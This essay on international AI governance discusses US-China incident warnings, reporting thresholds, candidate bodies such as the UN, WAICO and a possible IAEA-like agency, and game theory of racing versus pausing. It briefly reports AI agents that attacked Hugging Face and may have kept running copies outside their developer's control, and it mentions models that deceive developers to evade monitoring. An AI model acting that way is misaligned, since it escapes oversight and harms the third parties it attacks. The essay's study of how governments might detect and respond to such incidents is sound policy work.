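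Existing incident reporting narrows this gap somewhat. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, and New York's RAISE Act will add a similar requirement in January 2027. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, so EU authorities could learn of an accident at an American company before the US government does. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, in many cases within four hours, but those rules cover attacks and failures on an operator's own network, not attacks by a model on someone else's. Companies also report voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it published its account of the Hugging Face attack.

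Lee and Hedlin are right about the link between American developers and the federal government, which matters most for the channel. A California law does not guarantee that the federal official who answers Beijing's call will know about the incident. Their argument is weaker against a hotline meant only for crises, because two governments can use one to discuss an attack that both have learned about from the news.

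One proposal is for the United States to make testing of the most advanced models mandatory and create an enforceable process for responding to incidents. In China, the Cyberspace Administration would decide what companies must report, and technical bodies would check the results. The proposal also cites a framework developed by the Chinese company Z.ai and Concordia, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or with restricted access, and hold back red ones for review. The framework would help the two countries compare how dangerous a model is, but it applies before release, so they would still need a separate definition of an incident.

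### Defining an incident

If states had to warn others only after an incident caused damage, the warning would often come too late. Under California's law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although another clause covers some models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone. The nuclear agreements are better worded because they require a warning for a possible detonation or a likely release of radioactive material.

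The International Health Regulations offer a method for deciding early whether to warn other states. A government that detects an unusual outbreak asks whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment. For AI, the fourth question could be replaced by whether the developer is unsure that it has stopped every copy of the system. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met this test on July 20, because the agents' behavior was unexpected and similar behavior could easily reach computers abroad.

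That does not mean Washington should have warned Beijing. Hugging Face is an American company, and the 1986 convention does not require notice of a reactor accident whose effects stay within one country. The Medicare case did involve a government, Australia's, but a channel between the United States and China would leave out Australia and most other possible victims.

Negotiators also have to choose which dangers to cover. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Chinese university, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start, with cyberattacks and biological misuse as the first topics. Both governments want to stop terrorists and criminals, so they can share such warnings without admitting a failure of their own. Loss of control matters most for existential safety, but it is harder to report because the country sending the warning usually has to admit that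 one of its companies made a mistake. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends that the dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

The convention's list of contents can be adapted to AI fairly directly:

| A nuclear accident notice covers | An AI incident notice could cover |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the system acted without permission, on whose computers, and what it did |
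| Facility involved | Developer and model |
| Cause and likely development | How the system got out, and whether copies may still be running |
| Amount and type of radioactive release | Passwords, data or model weights that it took |
| Radiation measurements and weather | Accounts and network addresses that it used |
| Protective measures | What the developer has shut down, and what others should block |

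If the threshold for sending a warning were too low, the officials on duty would receive more warnings than they could handle. Companies run huge numbers of AI agents, and minor misbehavior is presumably common. The two sides could reserve immediate messages for systems that might still be running outside their developer's control, and exchange summaries of near misses every few months.

### Deadlines

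Existing deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If these limits had applied to the Hugging Face attack and the clock had started on July 20, OpenAI would have had to report by July 23 under New York's limit, July 25 under the EU's, or August 4 under California's 15-day limit. A report on any of these dates would come much too late to help stop software that can copy itself in minutes.

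These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or establishes what happened, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time. States could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do and to review them within a fixed period. They could also require a first notice within hours of a reasonable suspicion, even if the developer can report only that something has gone wrong, and a fuller notice later. The Early Notification Convention also has states send a first notice and then a fuller one. A developer might then send some false alarms, but it could withdraw them the next day.

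### Protecting the sender

A state can suffer for reporting an incident honestly. South African scientists identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and their government promptly told the World Health Organization. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expected sanctions or new export controls to follow a report about AI would be tempted to delay reporting an incident.

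The contents of a warning could also help a rival. A description of how an AI agent broke into a company may reveal a flaw that other companies have not fixed. Since 2021, China has required software makers to report such flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that state hackers see some of them. Chinese officials presumably have similar suspicions about American intelligence agencies. The two sides could agree to share only what others need to block the attack, and to leave out the technique until a fix exists. The nuclear convention lets a government mark information as confidential, though this would not stop an intelligence agency from reading it.

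Companies need some protection too, since a report could lead to lawsuits or a fall in the share price. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within 10 days. The program excludes crimes and accidents. AI developers could receive similar treatment for near misses. It would be hard to justify for an incident that had done serious harm, since a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly.

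A report may also be false. A government that had launched a cyberattack could blame it on an AI agent that a company had lost control of. The other government could check this claim against the developer's logs, but those may contain trade secrets and details of the model's abilities. The two governments would have to agree in advance which logs a developer must keep and who may see them, because they are unlikely to settle that during a crisis.

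## Bodies that could adopt the norms

The US and China can use their bilateral channel to warn each other, but not to write rules for other states. For that, states need a body that can adopt a text, and probably other bodies to supply the science and check compliance. Dozens of organizations already discuss AI, but very few can bind a government, and those that can have no expertise in testing models.

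### Dividing the work

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) divides the work that international bodies could do into eight functions. Four concern research and technology: conducting safety research, building scientific consensus about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Several of its authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such rules would restrain, though academics including Yoshua Bengio also contributed.

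A norm on loss of control requires somebody to do five jobs: establish the science, write the rule, test models, inspect sites and enforce the rule. The scheme proposed by Ho and colleagues covers the first four. It treats testing and inspection as one function, monitoring, but the two require different permissions. A tester needs access to a company's model, whereas an inspector needs a government's consent to enter its territory. Punishing violators is not among the scheme's eight functions. The closest is control of inputs, since a body that controlled chips could withhold them from a violator.

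Different organizations can do different parts of the work, just as the IAEA inspects but leaves penalties to the Security Council. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found some international work on setting AI standards and building consensus, but little on applying standards and almost no auditing or certification. Governments have since created several new bodies, most of which also work on science or discussion.

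### The United Nations

#### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations. The Assembly can also approve a treaty and open it for signature, which then binds the countries that ratify it. In 1996 it approved a treaty banning all nuclear tests, after India had blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament talks. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a conference the Assembly had convened, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. A majority could adopt an AI treaty in the same way, but it would not bind the United States or China unless they ratified it.

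The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States sponsored one on safe and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists both among the UN's main steps on AI. Both passed without a vote, partly because neither required anyone to stop an existing activity.

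Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the Assembly until September 2026, said that agreement among its members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). In the same week, she urged countries to act together to protect children without waiting for all 193 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

#### The scientific panel

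In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, chair the panel.

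In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the report's other findings. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lag behind. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent.

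The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This is probably wise, since proposing a limit on training compute, for example, would give governments that dislike the limit a reason to attack the science too. But another body then has to turn the findings into rules.

Ho and colleagues give the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for this kind of scientific body. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The AI panel's members speak for themselves, so it can work faster but governments can ignore it more easily. Some researchers have questioned whether the panel's first report establishes its independence. The panel's mandate lasts three years.

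#### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, and calls the Dialogue the first forum on AI governance open to every government under a mandate from the Assembly. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

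The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs but no negotiated agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries that can build and govern AI and those that cannot, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Loss of control is not on the list, although one session dealt with human oversight. EJIL: Talk! finds that the governments' statements contain very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

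The Dialogue also has a narrow mandate that excludes military uses, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports. The Assembly has authorized only one more session. It will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Supporters of a red line could use the session to find out how many governments would accept it, but they would need another body to adopt it.

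#### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council usually deals with a particular conflict, but in April 2004 it used this power to make a general rule. Resolution 1540 requires every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution about seven months earlier, in September 2003. A treaty with the same content would have taken years to negotiate and ratify, and some countries would have stayed out.

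A similar resolution could require every government to license its most advanced AI developers and report escapes. This would work better for norms about companies than for norms about governments' own projects, because any of the five permanent members could veto a text that threatened its military. A binding rule also does not guarantee compliance, since many countries were slow to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 required.

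The Council first discussed AI in 2023. In a September 2025 debate, speakers warned that weaponized AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. On September 23, 2026, the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and told the members that none of them could contain the threat alone, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves.

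Amodei made the most specific proposals. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, in July, and he wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he considered unequal access to powerful AI the biggest risk, and warned against decisions based on fear. Hugging Face would have a lot to lose from strict controls on publishing weights, because many people there depend on openly available models for their work.

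The governments disagreed about what to do next. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. The United States opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Council does not appear to have adopted any text.

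### Bodies outside the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries elsewhere may join. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides for itself. The convention generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and governments need not apply it to national security. It would therefore probably not cover a model that escaped during training or from a military laboratory. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

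The G7 countries and the European Union published the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for developers in October 2023, five months after their leaders had started the process. It comes closer to existential safety than the European treaty because it asks developers to look for models that can copy themselves or train other models. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a common OECD questionnaire about how they apply the code. The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they adopted at their summit the following month.

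Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government testers, in November 2024, and renamed it a year later to emphasize measurement. Its members include the United States and Britain but not China. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. They have more of the necessary skill than any UN body, but they cannot require companies to give them access to models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Because the institutes depend on voluntary access, they can improve the science of testing but cannot assure other governments that every dangerous model has been tested.

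China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No G7 or EU country was among them (The Business Times, *Waico*). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, a decision reported in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

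WAICO's stated purpose is to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair." In practice, it is meant to help members share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). It does not appear to have any power to test models or limit their development. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. However, it is a new intergovernmental organization based on a treaty, and its members could give it more responsibilities.

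The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its summit in June 2026. Its founding declaration is not binding and concerns the supply of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. The EU joined Pax Silica, and China has also invited it to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Other countries can evidently join both groups, but neither group includes both the United States and China.

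### Proposed bodies

#### An agency like the IAEA

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea of an AI agency a month later. Ho and colleagues describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ideally every country would belong, but they doubt that it could persuade the most important ones to join, or that its standards could keep up with the technology. An advisory body that Guterres appointed decided in September 2024 not to recommend an agency yet, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

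Governments would have to found such an agency by treaty, and the history of the IAEA gives an idea of how long that takes. On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that countries contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union first wanted a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons. The United States went ahead in 1954 with seven other countries, chosen mainly because they had nuclear technology or uranium, and the General Assembly endorsed the plan that December.

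The Soviet Union joined the talks in 1955. Early the next year 12 countries, now including the Soviet Union and India, revised the draft in Washington. India objected that strict inspections would keep poorer countries dependent on those that already had the technology, and France and Switzerland helped find a compromise. A conference of 81 countries approved the statute in October 1956. The statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and it took effect on July 29, 1957.

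That was almost three years and eight months after the speech and more than 11 years after January 1946, when the General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. The agency began with very little power to inspect. It adopted its first inspection rules in 1961 and began to check all the nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

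The UN panel estimates that the length of task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for as long as it took to found the IAEA, the length would grow by a factor of roughly 75 to 2,000. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. An agency designed around the models that existed when negotiations began would, in any case, face very different conditions by the time it opened. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, similarly complains that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

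Governments could move faster. Disagreement between the two main powers delayed the IAEA by more than a year, and no emergency hurried them. WAICO took only a year from proposal to signature, though it required much less of its members and did not have to satisfy the United States. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which gives them influence without a veto. An AI agency could usefully do the same for the countries with the most computing power, however long it took to set up.

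#### A framework convention with protocols

A *framework convention* states a goal and sets up regular meetings of its members, who later add detailed duties in separate agreements called *protocols*. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024. Any country could join the convention and then decide which protocols to accept. An AI convention might commit its members to preventing a permanent loss of control. Its first protocol might require them to warn others of incidents, and a later one might limit training.

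The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that contained almost no obligations. In September 1987, after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in the chemicals responsible. Its members can tighten those cuts by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change then binds all members without another ratification. A compute limit needs a similar procedure because algorithms improve every year, which weakens any fixed limit.

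The method failed with the 1992 climate convention. Its first protocol, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, set no emissions targets for China, and the United States never ratified it. A country can get credit for joining a convention and then refuse every protocol that would require it to give something up. Makers of ozone-destroying chemicals also had substitutes to sell, whereas there is no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model.

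#### A joint international laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI," named after the European center for particle physics, describe two different kinds of institution. The AI Safety Project in Ho and colleagues' paper would bring leading researchers together to work on safety, with computing resources and access to advanced models. It would have no authority over companies. Miotti's MAGIC would build the most advanced models itself and prohibit anyone else from doing so. This would require a treaty strong enough to close the leading projects in the United States and China, which would be harder to achieve than setting up the laboratory.

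The countries that paid for the organization would found it by agreement among themselves and become its members. Twelve European countries signed the convention for CERN in 1953, and it took effect the following year. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer match in membership because the United States, China and Russia all belong. But such projects can be slow. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested ITER to Ronald Reagan in 1985, the partners signed the agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished.

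Ho and colleagues worry that companies would not give a safety laboratory enough access to their models, and that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Fusion also has less immediate military value than AI. The United States and China could let their scientists work together on methods for detecting deception in small open models, but they would probably not share the weights of their best models.

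#### A club of leading states

A few governments could agree on standards and require other countries to meet them as a condition of access to trade or technology. The certification plan by Trager and colleagues works partly this way. Such a club does not need a treaty, so its members can found it with a joint declaration and begin work within months.

Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 created it in July 1989, and nine months later it published 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding. But when the task force blacklists a country, banks in other countries treat that country's transactions with suspicion, and most governments would rather change their laws than face that. China joined in 2007. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in a similar way in the 1970s with seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, and later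 admitted China.

For AI, the obvious members are the countries that design or make advanced chips and those that train the largest models. A club without China would not restrain Chinese developers, and might encourage them to rely on Chinese chips. Waiting for China to join later, as it did in both of these groups, would be much riskier for AI because Chinese models are only six to 12 months behind. Other countries would object to a club that included both China and the United States because it could set rules for almost everyone.

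#### A compact limited to extreme risks

The narrowest proposal is an agreement on a few dangers that no government wants, such as biological weapons and loss of control. It would leave out surveillance, jobs, bias and all other issues on which governments disagree. Amodei suggested an agreement of this kind to the Security Council. The United States and China could begin with a joint statement, as they did in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, and invite other countries to sign. The agreement would have no staff or inspectors at first, and would rely on national testing institutes for technical advice.

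Amodei's example, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, may be too easy. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons by any method, and resolution 1540 requires governments to stop terrorists from making them. The ban would add little to the law unless it also required developers to test their models and block dangerous requests. A commitment on loss of control would be new, since no treaty deals with it, but it would be harder to agree on because governments would have to say what their own companies must do.

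A compact's main advantage is that it does not require the United States to accept a global regulator. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

### How the bodies compare

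For the proposed bodies, the entries on speed come from the precedents above and are rough guesses.

| Body | Members | Legal force | Speed | Technical skill | Both the US and China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Recommendations; can open a treaty for signature | Months for a resolution, years for a treaty | Low | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | A report every year | High | Members do not represent states |
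| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | None | One more session, in May 2027 | Mixed | Yes |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Can bind all UN members | Months or less, without a veto | Low | Yes, both with a veto |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Binding | Years | Low | No; the US has only signed |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Seven states and the EU | Voluntary | Five months | Moderate, with OECD help | US only |
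| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | None | Months for a joint test | High | US only |
| WAICO | 38 founding states | Treaty, with no known limits on AI development | One year from proposal to signature | Unproven | China only |
| *Proposed:* agency like the IAEA | Ideally all states | Binding on members | About four years, and longer for inspections | High once it has staff | Necessary, but hard to achieve |
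| *Proposed:* framework convention | Ideally all states | Binding, mainly through protocols | Two to three years to a first protocol | Depends on its advisers | Possible; either could refuse protocols |
| *Proposed:* joint laboratory | States that pay | Covers only its own work, unless it has a monopoly | One year to several decades | High | Possible for safety research |
| *Proposed:* club of leading states | A few states at first | Usually voluntary, with pressure from trade | Under a year | High | Depends on the founders |
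| *Proposed:* extreme-risk compact | The US and China, then others | Political promise or treaty | Months for a promise | Borrowed from national institutes | Yes |

The Security Council is the only existing body in the table that can make binding decisions quickly and includes both leading AI powers, but it would need outside technical advice. The scientific panel and the institutes could supply some of it. The institutes would first have to include China's testers, or at least compare results with them, because China is unlikely to accept an American finding that a Chinese model is dangerous.

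The United States and China might agree within a few months on a compact to prevent loss of control, and a wider group could later turn it into a framework convention. The test ban of 1963 developed in roughly this way. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the text, and more than 100 other countries then joined. The risk is that no convention follows, leaving only a promise that nobody can check.

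### What governments want

President Trump told the General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He repeated this on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) reports that he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." ("SI" here means AI in general.) In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed very careful management.

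The statement can be read in two ways. If Trump objects to international bodies with power over American companies, he could still accept an agreement with China that each country enforces at home, and the incident channel suggests that he might. If he objects to "anything" that would restrain AI, he would presumably refuse a limit on training no matter who proposed it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took a position closer to the first reading at the Security Council. He urged governments to build up their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, which would allow common testing methods but not common rules.

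China supports a larger role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Earlier in the year, Xi had called for laws, technical monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI "always under human control," according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report, which Chinese and foreign experts wrote for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a global AI safety framework centered on the UN. Its view that American export controls make cooperation harder matches the Chinese government's, but the report is not official policy.

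China supports the UN's role, but its officials do not appear to have publicly endorsed a slowdown, and most of their requests favor faster development. When Xi opened the Shanghai conference in July, he criticized export restrictions on advanced chips and compared the development of AI to a symphony of international cooperation, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). He also warned against defining national security too broadly. China has an obvious reason to be wary of a worldwide pause at today's level, which would preserve the American lead. It also benefits from UN talks because most countries there want the cheaper access to AI that it offers.

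Britain, France and Canada have their own AI companies but are far behind the leaders, and all three want international rules. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop frameworks. Britain plans to put AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 cannot make binding rules, but both the United States and China belong to it, and an extreme-risk compact could start there. APEC also includes both countries. Its members approved a joint text on AI in 2025, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), although Trump had left before the leaders met.

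Most countries have no frontier developer. According to the UN panel, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 10 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Their governments mainly want access and a say in the rules. More than 1,500 organizations and individuals sent written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Respondents were self-selected, so the result is only a rough guide to opinion.

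Access includes the means to build and govern AI, as well as permission to use it. The Geneva summary calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions so that developing countries can build and govern AI themselves, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At WAICO's first summit, Iran demanded affordable and nondiscriminatory access to models and computing power, and blamed technological restrictions for widening the gap between countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many US partners in Pax Silica also wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

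These demands conflict with some of the measures that existential safety may require. Many governments would see a treaty that limited chips or kept dangerous weights secret as a way for two countries to protect their lead, much as India saw strict nuclear inspections in 1956. The conflict is limited, because a hospital in Kenya does not need a model that can break into computers or design a virus. Governments without frontier developers could also ask for their own experts to take part when an institute tests a model that could affect them, which would improve safety and burden the leading powers little. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying at the opening of the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table." If Washington and Beijing negotiated a compact alone, the other 191 members of the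 UN would have no seat at the start, though their people would face the same risk of extinction.

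## Why states would accept a norm and keep to it

No authority can force the great powers to keep an AI agreement, so it would last only while they preferred keeping it to breaking it. They might keep it because restraint serves their interests. They might also come to see the forbidden act as shameful, as many people now see the use of nuclear weapons.

### Restraint as self-interest

Critics of a halt on superintelligence often argue that each country would do better to keep developing it, whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) tests that argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt.

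In the game, two states capable of building superintelligence each choose once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. This happens 15 percent of the time if the winner raced and never if it paused. Racing also makes a state faster. The extra speed helps more when σ, the uncertainty about the technology, is low, because a small lead then settles the race.

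A mutual pause serves a state's own interest when

*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *L* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a state that races and wins keeps control (0.85), and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. The table gives one state's expected payoff on each side of that figure.

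| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the *prisoner's dilemma* that critics have in mind. At *C* = 3, a state does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause can last if each trusts the other to keep to it, but a mutual race can last too. When *C* is above about 8.9, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

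These values of *C* are easier to judge as gambles. If a government were certain to lose the race safely but could choose victory with some risk of catastrophe instead, it would accept a risk of up to 39 percent at *C* = 1.6 and up to 10 percent at *C* = 8.9. A government that would refuse the gamble at 10 percent should therefore pause whatever its rival does. Most people would probably refuse if the catastrophe were extinction, but governments have sometimes run large risks to avoid defeat.

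The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, and someone who agrees with LeCun would put it far lower. In their model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed, which reduces the effect of changing the estimate. If a state could gain the same speed at a 1 percent risk, *C* would have to exceed about 38 for a mutual pause to serve its interest.

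The model also treats a pause as slow and perfectly safe development, so one of the two paused states still wins, whereas in a real moratorium nobody would. If a government valued an unfinished race no more than a defeat, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. The paper lists other simplifications, including a single round of play, only two players, and the assumption that a country decides as one person would. A president facing an election might care more about the next two years than about the national interest.

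Incentives change when one state is ahead, which matters for the United States and China. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. At *C* = 3, the leader should pause because it will probably win anyway. But the state behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, which makes the risk worthwhile for it. The same harm from catastrophe that lets two equal states pause together therefore does not deter the weaker of two unequal states from racing. An agreement would have to include close monitoring of the weaker state or give it something in return for pausing.

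Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful, and that this shift would move the world toward a stable pause. Their government evidence mostly dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

### The risk of war

The game leaves out war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack first. A race would also increase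 tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

These dangers strengthen the case for restraint. If any race carried a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as losing control, the threshold for two equal states would fall from 1.6 to just under 1. The 5 percent is illustrative, since nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and either country seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But in 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

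They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they trace most talk of an AI race to people and companies in the United States. If they are right, an American effort to win the race could push China into racing. The public record is weak evidence, though, because a government with a secret program would try to hide it.

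Some cooperation would serve both countries in an AI race, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals similarly share methods for keeping AI under control. This would need no treaty, although a government might worry that better control would also make its rival's AI more useful.

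### How earlier agreements changed the payoffs

Governments have little control over how bad a catastrophe would be, but they can make restraint more rewarding. In Roussel and colleagues' model, letting the loser keep 30 percent of the prize lowers the threshold for two equal states from 1.6 to 0.8.

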